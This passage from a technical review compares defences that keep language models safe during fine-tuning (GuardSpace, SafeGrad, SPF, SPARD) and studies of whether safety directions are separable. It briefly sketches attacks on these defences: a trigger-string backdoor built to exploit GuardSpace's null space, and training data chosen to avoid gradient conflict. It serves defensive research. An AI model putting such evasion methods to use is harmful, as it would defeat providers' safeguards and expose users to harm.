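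In a more direct test, they built the projector from 520 prompts about gender, race, nationality and religion in ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements about social groups, and tested on 340 prompts about disability. The harmful score was 0.59%, the same as the original model's, compared with 3.82% for AsFT and 34.41% for LoRA. This is good evidence that protection carries over to a new topic. It is weaker evidence that protection carries over to new phrasing, because all the prompts came from one dataset and probably share a style.

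GuardSpace's results on other sets of harmful prompts were mostly good. On OR-Bench, it scored 4.1%, against 23.7% for AsFT. On HEx-PHI, the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues assembled for their 2023 experiments, it scored 18.8%, worse than both AsFT (12.7%) and the original model (15.2%). However, its attack success rate on the same prompts was 3.3%, lower than AsFT's 13.6%.

### How small counts as zero

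Zhang and colleagues write that they keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, but they give no numerical cut-off. Exact zeros would be surprising, because most layers in Llama-2-7B take 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts supply more vectors than that even at eight tokens each. Unless those vectors lie in a smaller subspace, C has no zero eigenvalues, so P is zero and the adapter cannot learn. The GuardSpace adapters did learn, so the code presumably counts small eigenvalues as zero.

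Researchers in knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model, are more open about this approximation. GuardSpace cites *AlphaEdit* (2024), which uses the same kind of projector to change some facts while preserving others. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that such work treats singular values below a threshold, for example 0.02, as zero. *EvoEdit* (2025) gives 0.01 as an example and explains that singular values are rarely exactly zero. In safety research, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds nearly the same projector as GuardSpace from eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a small threshold, and writes the identity with ≈ instead of =.

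The difference matters for an attack. If P keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is below τ, then PX is small but not zero, and

‖BAPX‖ ≤ √τ ‖BA‖,

where the bars mean the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The permitted change on the reference prompts now grows with the adapter, so it is no longer true that B and A can take any values without effect. Longer or more aggressive training could produce a larger leak. The cut-off also interacts with the size of the reference set. C adds up over tokens, so doubling the set roughly doubles its eigenvalues, and a fixed τ then leaves fewer directions for training.

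Such leaks can be serious in *AlphaEdit*. On Llama-3-8B, *BetaEdit* found that the disturbance to knowledge *AlphaEdit* was meant to protect grew as edits accumulated, and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older editing method without the projector. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) traces the problem to estimating the null space from a finite sample. Thousands of edits differ from one fine-tuning run, so we can't infer from these findings how much GuardSpace leaks. Comparing layer outputs on the reference prompts before and after training would show how much, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. *FisherEdit* (2026) raises a question about *AlphaEdit* that also applies to GuardSpace: how much of the preservation comes from the projection and how much from the choice of threshold.

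An approximate projector can still help a great deal. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, by default with harmless data. The average harmful score was 50.2% after ordinary training and 17.8% with the projector. Adding a penalty on changes to internal features associated with refusal lowered it to 12.8%. On Mistral, however, the combination scored worse than the projector alone, at 23.8% against 19.3%. They argue that constraining weights can never be enough, because a layer with fixed weights still gives a different output when its input shifts. This concern is reasonable for their own method, which projects only one matrix in each block, but it doesn't apply to reference prompts when every trained layer has an exact projector.

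### Results with harmful examples in the data

The training set in the main GuardSpace experiment had 1,000 examples, of which 100 were openly harmful and 900 were school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the separate effects of the adapter's initialization and the projector, and includes results from the same test on news classification and on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Llama-2, mathematics: accuracy | Llama-2, mathematics: harmful score | Llama-2, news: harmful score | Mistral, mathematics: harmful score | Mistral, news: harmful score |
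|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.8% | 56.0% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Adapter start only | 28.6% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Projector only | 26.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 28.0% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |

Nearly all the safety comes from the projector. The special initialization does not improve safety by itself, and when Llama-2 was fine-tuned on news classification, it made the model far more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. This is evidence against the idea that the 128 weakest components are irrelevant to safety. They appear safe to train only when the projector restricts how training changes them.

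The other defences in the comparison mostly work by changing the data or the loss. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the training data. BEA ties a hidden trigger phrase to safe answers. Lisa starts from either a base or an aligned model, trains it in two phases, and limits how far it drifts between them. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics at each of five unsafe ratios, and accuracy averaged over those ratios.

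| Method | Clean data | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| Lisa (base) | 39.6% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Lisa (aligned) | 14.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 43.6% | 21.0% |
| BEA | 6.4% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 20.8% |
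| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

GuardSpace's harmful score barely changes as the share of harmful data rises, as the identity predicts if the test prompts lie close to the reference subspace. The gap between GuardSpace and the other methods is too large to be explained by variation between runs. The accuracy column is less informative because GuardSpace trains 128 components per layer while the LoRA baseline has rank 8, so part of GuardSpace's small accuracy advantage may come from its larger adapter.

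The table omits SABT, which limits how much training can change the first few tokens of an answer, because Zhang and colleagues tested it only at a ratio of 0.10. On mathematics, its harmful score was 4.0%, nearly the same as GuardSpace's 3.6%, but its accuracy was lower, at 21.8%. Across four tasks, its harmful score averaged 7.8%, compared with 2.7% for GuardSpace.

It is less clear whether GuardSpace restores the original level of safety or improves on it. The final paper gives the original Llama-2 model a harmful score of 4.4%, which makes GuardSpace's 3.6% look like an improvement. In the October 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model 2.4%, although the scores after fine-tuning were the same in both versions. On newer models, GuardSpace left some damage. At a ratio of 0.10 on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.6% before training, 74.0% after LoRA and 12.0% with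 GuardSpace. On Gemma-2-9B, SafeInstr matched GuardSpace's harmful score of 2.8% and kept accuracy at 76.2%, six points higher than GuardSpace did.

Enlarging the reference set lowered the harmful score until the set reached about 220 prompts. With 120 prompts used to build the projector, the harmful score on mathematics was 24.8%, worse than AsFT's 14.4%. With 220 it fell to 4.4%, and it stayed between 3.6% and 5.2% for sets of up to 520. A small set leaves unprotected many directions that other harmful prompts use, as in the three-axis example. The plateau suggests that a few hundred prompts cover most of what the test prompts have in common, though a test set with more varied phrasing might need more.

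Zhang and colleagues also replaced the projector with a random one, to check that the benefit comes from this particular null space and not from restricting training in general. The attack success rate was close to 100% after every epoch. They take this as confirmation, but training with no projector did far less damage, which is odd because a random restriction shouldn't be worse than no restriction. The random projector may have broken the model, so that nonsense answers counted as successful attacks.

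The projector appears to preserve more than refusals. After training on film reviews, GuardSpace scored 45.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 46.1% for the original model and 42.5% for LoRA. Harmful and harmless questions share vocabulary and grammar, so freezing the response to one probably freezes part of the response to the other. This helped here, but it might hinder a customer who wants to change the model's general behaviour. Zhang and colleagues check for excessive refusal by showing the model's sensible answers to three borderline questions, but three are too few to rule the problem out.

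### What the attackers knew

Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on data with harmless answers, so their results concern accidental damage rather than harmful fine-tuning. They also tested an attack on the finished model, in which each AdvBench prompt ended with a suffix designed to defeat refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned with SaLoRA resisted this attack about as well as the original model. But the suffix had been optimised against Vicuna and Llama-2, so it was not tailored to Llama-3.1 or to SaLoRA.

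Zhang and colleagues tested the mixing attacker, who sampled harmful examples at random from an existing collection and did not try to exploit the projector. In their clean-data test, which used ordinary mathematics with no harmful answers, GuardSpace reduced the harmful score from 8.8% to 2.8%. Neither paper tested identity shifting or harmless-looking data chosen to weaken refusals.

An informed customer would try to exploit the null space. For example, they could begin every harmful training prompt with an unusual string, so that its vectors have large components in the null space, and then use the same string when questioning the finished model. The adapter could then learn to comply with such prompts. The model might still refuse ordinary test prompts, which lack the string, so the harmful score could stay low. The customer would need some idea of the reference set, but the datasets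 in these papers are public, and anyone with a copy of the model can compute a projector from them.

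## SafeGrad, SPF and SPARD: removing the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety

GuardSpace fixes its protected directions before training starts, while SafeGrad, SPF and SPARD work with gradients during training. All three use harmful prompts with safe answers to identify which weight changes would make the model less safe, then cancel or reverse those changes. A provider needs the chat model and some safe answers, but not the base model.

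### The conflict rule

Let u be the gradient of the loss on the customer's data. Let s be the gradient of a safety loss, which is low when the model answers the reference prompts safely. A training step of size η moves the weights by −ηu, and if the step is small, the safety loss changes by about

−η(u·s).

If u·s is negative, a step that helps the customer's task makes the safety loss rise. Yi and colleagues call this a conflict. When SafeGrad detects one, it replaces u with

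u′ = u − (u·s / s·s)s,

which is at right angles to s. When u·s is zero or positive, u stays as it is.

Suppose a model has three weights, with u = (3, −4, 0) and s = (0, 2, 0). Then u·s = −8, so an ordinary step raises the safety loss by about 8η. The rule changes u to (3, 0, 0), which reduces the expected rise to zero. The task loss still falls, but by about 9η instead of 25η. This guarantee is first-order, meaning that it leaves out effects proportional to η² or higher powers.

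The guarantee covers only the safety loss that the provider measures. Suppose a second safety behaviour, absent from the reference set, has a loss with gradient (−1, 1, 0). The ordinary step would raise that loss by 7η, and the projected step still raises it by 3η, because the rule leaves the first coordinate of u unchanged. Projection can also do worse than the ordinary step. If the second gradient were (−1, −1, 0), the ordinary step would lower that loss by η, while the projected step would raise it by 3η. This seems unlikely for two kinds of refusal, whose gradients probably point in similar directions. It is more plausible for safe behaviour that isn't a refusal, such as giving careful advice to someone in distress.

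The guarantee also assumes that the weights move exactly along the projected gradient. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate and mixes in earlier gradients. If s = (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), their inner product is zero. But if the optimiser then triples the second coordinate, the step follows (1, −3), whose inner product with s is −2, so the safety loss rises.

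SafeGrad has some margin against such errors because it also trains the model towards safety at every step, even when there is no conflict. The full step follows u′ + ρs, where ρ is normally 1. In the three-weight example, this sum is (3, 2, 0), and the step lowers the measured safety loss by 4η. The second loss, whose gradient is (−1, 1, 0), rises by η instead of 3η.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a variant that avoids favouring either objective. When the gradients conflict, it picks one at random and projects it against the other. It loses the safety guarantee whenever it picks the safety gradient. In the example, s would become (0.96, 0.72, 0), and after adding the unchanged u, the resulting step would raise the safety loss by 6.56η.

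### SafeGrad's safety loss

An ordinary training loss rewards the model only for the exact words of a safe answer. SafeGrad instead compares the model's whole probability distribution with the original model's. Let P₀(w) be the probability that the original model gives to w as the next word piece, and P(w) the probability after some fine-tuning. The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

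KL(P₀‖P) = Σ P₀(w) log(P₀(w) / P(w)),

where the sum runs over every possible word piece. It is zero when the distributions match. Suppose the original model starts its reply with a refusing word 90% of the time and a complying word 10% of the time. If fine-tuning shifts these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. At 50% each, it is about 0.37.

The KL loss needs far fewer safe examples. With ten examples, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using the ordinary loss, which needed at least 100 examples to reach comparable safety. However, the KL loss requires more computation because the provider must also run the original model. In a 1,000-step test, LoRA training used 7.3 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, SafeGrad with the ordinary loss used 14.4, and SafeGrad with the KL loss used 27.7.

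The KL loss also keeps the projection from acting on the first training step. A LoRA adapter starts at zero, so the divergence is initially at its minimum, where its gradient is zero and there is no conflict to detect. The safety gradient becomes nonzero only after training has begun to change the model's answers to the reference prompts, so SafeGrad corrects small drifts but does not prevent the first one. The loss pulls the model back to its original answers even where those were unsafe.

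### SafeGrad's results

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models for ten epochs on 1,000 examples, using 100 safe examples for the projection. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table gives harmful scores for Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned on film reviews at each unsafe ratio. It also includes PTST, which leaves the safety instruction out of the prompt during fine-tuning and adds it when people use the model.

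| Method | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad's score hardly changes as the share of harmful data grows. Its average over the same ratios was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% for LoRA. On school mathematics with Gemma, SafeGrad scored 3.8%, compared with 33.2% for LoRA, and was more accurate, at 66.2% versus 60.0%.

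It is hard to say how much of this comes from the projection. At a ratio of 0.20, SafeGrad with the ordinary loss scored 11.7%, far below SafeInstr's 32.7%. However, SafeGrad also gives the safe examples their own batch at every step, while SafeInstr dilutes them among the customer's examples. The experiments that vary the safety loss, the number of safe examples and ρ all keep the projection, so they don't show what the KL loss would achieve without it.

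The measured conflict between the two gradients adds to the doubt. Their cosine was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.16, projection keeps 98.7% of the gradient's length, so nearly all of the gradient from purely harmful data passes through. Either the dangerous part is concentrated in the small piece that projection removes, or much of the protection comes from the added safety gradient.

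Benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but the projection does nothing if benign data produces no conflict. Many individual steps could still conflict even though the average on clean data is near zero, and *NeuronGuard* reports conflict in a large fraction of steps. The geometric studies in the next section address how far safety and usefulness share directions.

### SPF and the single safety example

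Zhang, Hu and colleagues (a different team from GuardSpace's) introduced safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They found that safety gradients occupy a small subspace while task gradients spread over a much larger one, that the two often conflict, and that one safe example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. SPF removes the parts of the customer's gradient that conflict with the safety subspace.

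The rule can be written using orthogonal unit vectors s₁, …, sₖ, each pointing in a direction that raises the safety loss. It subtracts (u·sᵢ)sᵢ from the gradient u whenever u·sᵢ is negative. With a single direction, this is SafeGrad's rule. As with GuardSpace, protecting more directions leaves less freedom to learn the task.

*Safety at One Shot*, by most of the same researchers, gives detailed evidence for estimating safety from one example. They took the gradient from a single refusal and ranked its directions by singular value decomposition. The strongest 20 accounted for 86% of its squared length in Llama-2-7B-Chat and between 92% and 95% in three newer models. Their measure of the overlap between one example and a whole batch, mentioned earlier, was

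φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū),

where the columns of U and Ū are the output directions of the two gradients and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. For three general refusals and four models, φ ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

These values are high, but φ ignores signs, so a gradient and its exact opposite would score 1. The values therefore show that different refusals involve the same directions, but not whether they push the weights the same way along those directions.

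The repair experiments in the same paper test that more directly, by fine-tuning models on harmful data and then training them for ten epochs on one refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the repair cut the attack success rate from 95.5% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The final rates for Mistral and Qwen were slightly below their rates before any fine-tuning. When the harmful examples were mixed with mathematics problems, Llama's rate fell from 93.6% to zero and its accuracy stayed at 84.7%. The repair also lowered the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 12.4% to zero after benign fine-tuning, although OpenAI's service required ten examples instead of one.

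The choice of example mattered, however. On a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, a general refusal about bypassing security checks reduced the rate to zero, while a refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4% and one about tailored financial advice to 15.2%. One example evidently captures most of what different refusals have in common, but a provider using SPF has reason to choose it carefully.

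### What a bound on safety drift requires

Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that SPF limits safety drift, the rise in safety loss over training, while still converging on the customer's task. Standard assumptions show what such a limit depends on. Suppose that

- the safety gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move,
- the customer's gradient never has length greater than G, and
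- the part of the safety gradient outside the estimated subspace never has length greater than ε.

The projected gradient cannot raise the safety loss to first order through the directions inside the subspace. It can do so through the part outside, by at most ηεG per step. The curvature of the loss adds at most βη²G²/2. After T steps, the total rise is therefore no more than

T(ηεG + βη²G²/2).

Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the curvature term but leaves the first term unchanged. Smaller steps therefore can't compensate for an incomplete safety subspace, so the quality of the single-example estimate matters. The bound also grows with the length of training, and nobody knows β for a large model well enough to compute a useful bound. Even a small bound would apply only to the measured safety loss, not to the harmful score on new prompts.

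In the SPF paper's experiments, the method kept performance on the customer's task and recovered nearly all of the original safety, even after adversarial fine-tuning and prolonged training. The resulting models also resisted jailbreak prompts.

### SPARD: train, check and correct

*SPARD* starts from a constraint: make the task loss as low as possible while keeping the safety loss at or below a threshold τ. Each round begins with an ordinary step on the customer's data. The method then measures the safety loss ℓ at the new weights. If ℓ is at most τ, training continues. Otherwise, it computes the safety gradient g and moves the weights by −αg, where

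α = (ℓ − τ) / (g·g).

To first order, this is the shortest move that brings the safety loss back to τ. If ℓ = 0.28, τ = 0.20 and g = (0, 2, 0), then α = 0.02 and the loss falls by 0.08. SPARD responds to accumulated safety loss rather than to a conflict in the current step, so it never calculates u·s and can correct drift that SafeGrad's first-order rule would miss.

In practice, the correction is much weaker than the formula alone would give, because SPARD caps α at the learning rate, 0.00005, to keep training stable. With that cap, the loss in the example falls by 0.0002 instead of 0.08. The full correction would fit under the cap only if g·g were at least 1,600. If g·g is smaller, SPARD's projection amounts to a small ordinary training step on safe data, taken only when the safety loss is too high. Removing the cap lowered the average attack success rate from 9.5% to 5.0% but cut accuracy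 on mathematics from 85.8% to 81.9%.

The other half of the method selects the safe data. It gives each safe example a relevance score q, which is its highest similarity to anything in the customer's dataset, measured from the model's internal vectors. With mathematics data containing harmful examples, the attack success rate was 68.8% when the safe examples had low similarity to the dataset and 11.4% when they had moderate to high similarity. It rose to 16.6% when they were extremely similar, probably because they then covered too narrow a range of harms.

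SPARD therefore balances relevance against diversity with a determinantal point process, a probability rule that favours sets whose members differ from one another. For two examples whose similarity to each other is c, the selection weight is

q₁⁸ q₂⁸ (1 − c²),

using the paper's default emphasis on relevance. Two examples with relevance 0.95 and similarity 0.9 have a weight of about 0.08. Replacing one with an example of relevance 0.85, whose similarity to the other is only 0.5, raises the weight to about 0.14, so the more varied pair wins. The selected examples number 3% of the fine-tuning data. On Qwen, this selection gave an average attack success rate of 9.5%, compared with 15.9% for random selection and 16.5% for relevance alone.

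Choosing safe examples by their relevance to the customer's dataset helps partly because that dataset includes the harmful examples. The safe examples came from the same four collections as the harmful ones, so the search tends to find safe answers to prompts much like the attacker's. It would find no close match for a harmful topic missing from the provider's pool.

### SPARD's results and its retest of SafeGrad

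The main experiments added harmful examples equal in number to 10% of the task's original training set. GPT-4o mini graded answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share graded above 2. The table shows averages over attacks from the four collections.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics: attack success | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics: attack success | Accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B, science: attack success | Accuracy |
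|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% | 19.0% | 77.6% |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% | 40.3% | 83.7% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% | 18.8% | 78.9% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 20.6% | 83.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% | 14.5% | 83.3% |

SPARD left every model safer than it was before fine-tuning, while keeping nearly all of the gain in accuracy. It must therefore be adding new refusals as well as preserving old ones, and the match between its safe data and the test prompts probably helps. It added 8% to training time on Qwen, compared with 54% for SafeGrad.

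SafeGrad did very badly on Llama-3.2-3B, where one of the four attacks succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 99.8% with no defence. The conditions were harsher than in SafeGrad's own tests, with a learning rate five times as high, adapters of rank 32 instead of 8, and a different judge. Competing researchers may also tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But the same settings did far less damage on Qwen, and when the researchers trained all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeGrad reduced attack success from 74.0% to 23.2%, not far from SPARD's 17.4%. SafeGrad's flat line of scores near 4% therefore depends on the model, the attack data and the training settings, and doesn't hold for the conflict rule in general.

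### What the attackers tried

Yi and colleagues tested only the mixing attacker, so all their harmful scores come from data with openly harmful examples. They used clean data to measure gradient conflict, but not to test whether SafeGrad prevents accidental damage. The main SPARD experiments have the same limits. They used four collections of harmful examples, with no clean-data condition and no attacker who adapted to the method.

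Zhang, Hu and colleagues included adversarial fine-tuning, and their tests of SPF also cover identity shifting, which a later section discusses. *Safety at One Shot* covers the widest range of data, including identity shifting and three benign tasks. Fine-tuning on one of these tasks, dialogue summarisation, raised Llama's attack success rate to 30.9%, and the repair brought it down to zero. In another attack, a hidden trigger made Llama comply with 92.7% of harmful prompts, and the repair again reduced the rate to zero.

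One of its attackers knew the exact question in the repair example and added a harmful answer to that question to the training data. The repair still worked, but that was only one example out of 101. An informed customer could make more use of this knowledge, for example by choosing data that doesn't conflict with s. Against SPARD, the customer could also leave out openly harmful prompts, so the relevance score would have no attack to match. Neither Yi and colleagues nor *SPARD* tested these strategies.

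## Are safety directions separate from useful ones?

All the defences described so far work only if the changes that make a model unsafe lie in different directions from the changes that help with a customer's task. Otherwise, blocking one also blocks the other. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They found no linear subspace that affects only safety, and argue that defences such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA therefore face a basic limit. Their evidence is strongest against subspaces built from the alignment difference, and applies less to defences that use gradients or the layer inputs from harmful prompts.

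### Measuring energy and overlap

Ponkshe and colleagues computed an alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's, as Safe LoRA and AsFT do. Because this update also contains general instruction-following, they made a narrower safety update by training base models only on question-and-answer pairs labelled safe in BeaverTails. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to rank the update's output directions and made the strongest k the columns of a matrix U. The projector P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a later fine-tuning update Δ that lies along those directions, and I − P keeps the rest. *LoX* (2025) defines its safety subspace the same way and proposes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting these directions.

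The energy-kept ratio is the share of an update's squared length that lies inside the subspace:

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

A subspace containing only the rightward direction keeps 9/25, or 0.36, of the energy of the arrow that runs three squares right and four up. A random subspace with a quarter of all the directions keeps about a quarter of any update's energy, so a much higher share would mean that more of the update lies in the subspace than expected by chance. For one random control, Ponkshe and colleagues picked k directions at random from the whole alignment update. For the other, they took k directions from a matrix of random numbers.

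To compare two updates, they took the strongest output directions of each and measured subspace overlap with the formula that *Safety at One Shot* applied to refusal gradients. For example, in a 100-dimensional space, two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes have an average overlap of 0.02.

### Keeping only the alignment directions

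In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. They projected each update and added the result back to the chat model. They then either measured accuracy on school mathematics or had GPT-4o mini grade answers to AdvBench prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

The fraction of energy kept rose linearly with the number of directions for both useful and harmful updates, and the alignment directions kept no more than random ones. By this measure, neither kind of update is concentrated in the alignment subspace. But the fraction ignores signs, so it can't rule out the proposal in *LoX* that a small opposing component causes the damage.

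The effects on behaviour varied more. The table shows the results when the projection kept a quarter of the directions, either the strongest alignment directions or directions from a random matrix.

| Model | Accuracy before | Alignment quarter | Random quarter | Full useful update | Harm grade before | Alignment quarter | Random quarter | Full harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
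| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% | 21% | 17% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

In Llama-3.2 1B, the alignment quarter preserved 35% of the accuracy gain and 39% of the rise in harm, about twice as much as the random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions strongly affect behaviour, whatever data the model is trained on.

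The three larger models fit that account less well. In Llama-2 7B, the alignment quarter preserved 36% of the rise in harm, compared with 10% for the random quarter, but 40% of the accuracy gain, compared with 30%. The alignment directions may therefore matter more for harm than for mathematics. This is uncertain because the full accuracy gain in these models was only 7 to 11 points, so a one-point change shifts the percentages a lot. Either way, the result is a problem for Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment difference. In all five models, that part of a harmful update did more damage than a random part with the same energy.

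Both candidate subspaces have weaknesses. Alignment had raised Llama-2's mathematics accuracy from 5% to 20%, so we expect its directions to be useful for mathematics. The narrower safety update should avoid this problem, but the training that produced it had little effect. Llama-2's harm grade was 4.27 before safety tuning and 3.54 afterwards, while Meta's chat model scored 1.74. The safety update gave similar results to the alignment update, but these are weak evidence about which directions produce safety because the tuned model was still mostly unsafe.

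### Filtering harm out of a mixed update

The second experiment is closer to what a provider faces. Ponkshe and colleagues trained each chat model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the alignment directions. They report that accuracy and harm fell together.

The paper describes the projection inconsistently. In the text, the projection removes the alignment directions, but in the captions of the results tables, it keeps them. The scores also rise with the chosen fraction, as they would if the fraction were the share kept. The table here uses a fraction of one half because the random control is then the same under both readings. Each cell gives accuracy, then the harm grade.

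| Model | Before | Full mixed update | Half, split by alignment | Half, split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 2.80 | 37%, 3.60 | 25%, 3.05 | 22%, 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 52%, 1.79 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 1.74 | 30%, 3.08 | 25%, 2.15 | 25%, 2.15 |

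Splitting by alignment beat the random split only in Llama-3.2 1B. The other random control for that model gave a harm grade of 3.03, so the advantage is probably noise. Choosing the alignment directions seems to have been no better than choosing directions at random.

The trade-off wasn't strictly proportional, however. A random half of the directions preserved half of Llama-2's accuracy gain but only 31% of its rise in harm. Shrinking an update can therefore improve safety more than it reduces usefulness, even without knowing which directions affect safety. This is a reason to compare every projection defence with a random projection, or with simply shrinking the update.

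Ponkshe and colleagues also used the two smaller Qwen models to check whether general damage or excessive refusal explained the results. Neither did, because projection left MMLU scores almost unchanged and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless questions. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model didn't separate safety from learning either.

### Overlap between updates and between prompts

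The third experiment looked for shared directions without assuming that the alignment update contains them. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning would presumably both act there, in opposite directions, and overlap more with each other than with the useful update from mathematics training. But the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any of the five models. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most. With the narrower safety update, the safety and useful updates overlapped most. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. The pattern held when the researchers aligned Llama-3.2 1B themselves with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

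Part of this may come from how they made the updates. The useful and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment updates came from much longer training by Meta and Alibaba. But that doesn't explain the overlap between useful and safety updates. All these comparisons are also limited because the measure compares only output directions. Two updates can have an overlap of 1 even if one changes the model's response to harmful prompts and the other its response to mathematics problems.

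In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the internal vectors that harmful and mathematics prompts produce. They ran chat models and fine-tuned versions of them on 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 harmful prompts from each of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and recorded each layer's vector for the last generated token. Vectors from the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics. The results were similar for earlier tokens and when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset replaced the mathematics prompts.

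This shows that harmful and mathematics prompts use many of the same directions, but a model could still distinguish them easily. Suppose both produce vectors that vary along the same 100 directions, but one coordinate is always positive for harmful prompts and negative for mathematics prompts. The overlap is 1, yet the sign of that coordinate separates them perfectly. In the SaLoRA study, simple classifiers could distinguish harmful from benign material at every layer. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find individual directions that control refusal in a particular model, but they doubt that these directions affect only safety or that they stay the same after further training.

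### What shared directions cost the defender

Let c be the cosine between a harmful update and a useful one. Removing the harmful direction completely leaves the useful update with

√(1 − c²)

of its length. If the harmful update is (3, 4) and the useful one is (4, 3), then c = 0.96, and projection reduces the useful update to (1.12, −0.84), which is 28% of its original length. A gentler rule that removes only half of the component along (3, 4) keeps 56%. But harmful training can then still move along (3, 4) at half speed, and reach the same point by taking twice as many steps. At c = 0.1, complete removal costs the useful update only 0.5% of its length.

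Subspaces can overlap heavily even when c is low, because two updates in the same plane can be at right angles. Removing one then leaves the other unchanged. A defence could therefore block one known harmful update with little loss of usefulness, even if Ponkshe and colleagues are right about shared subspaces.

An adaptive attacker makes the problem harder. If many updates in the plane are harmful, the provider has to block the whole plane, including the direction the task needs. *Safety Anchor* gives some reason to expect many such updates, since harmful training succeeded even in randomly chosen low-rank subspaces. Ponkshe and colleagues used fixed datasets, so they didn't measure how much an attacker could gain by choosing data to exploit the overlap.

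### Why some defences keep their accuracy

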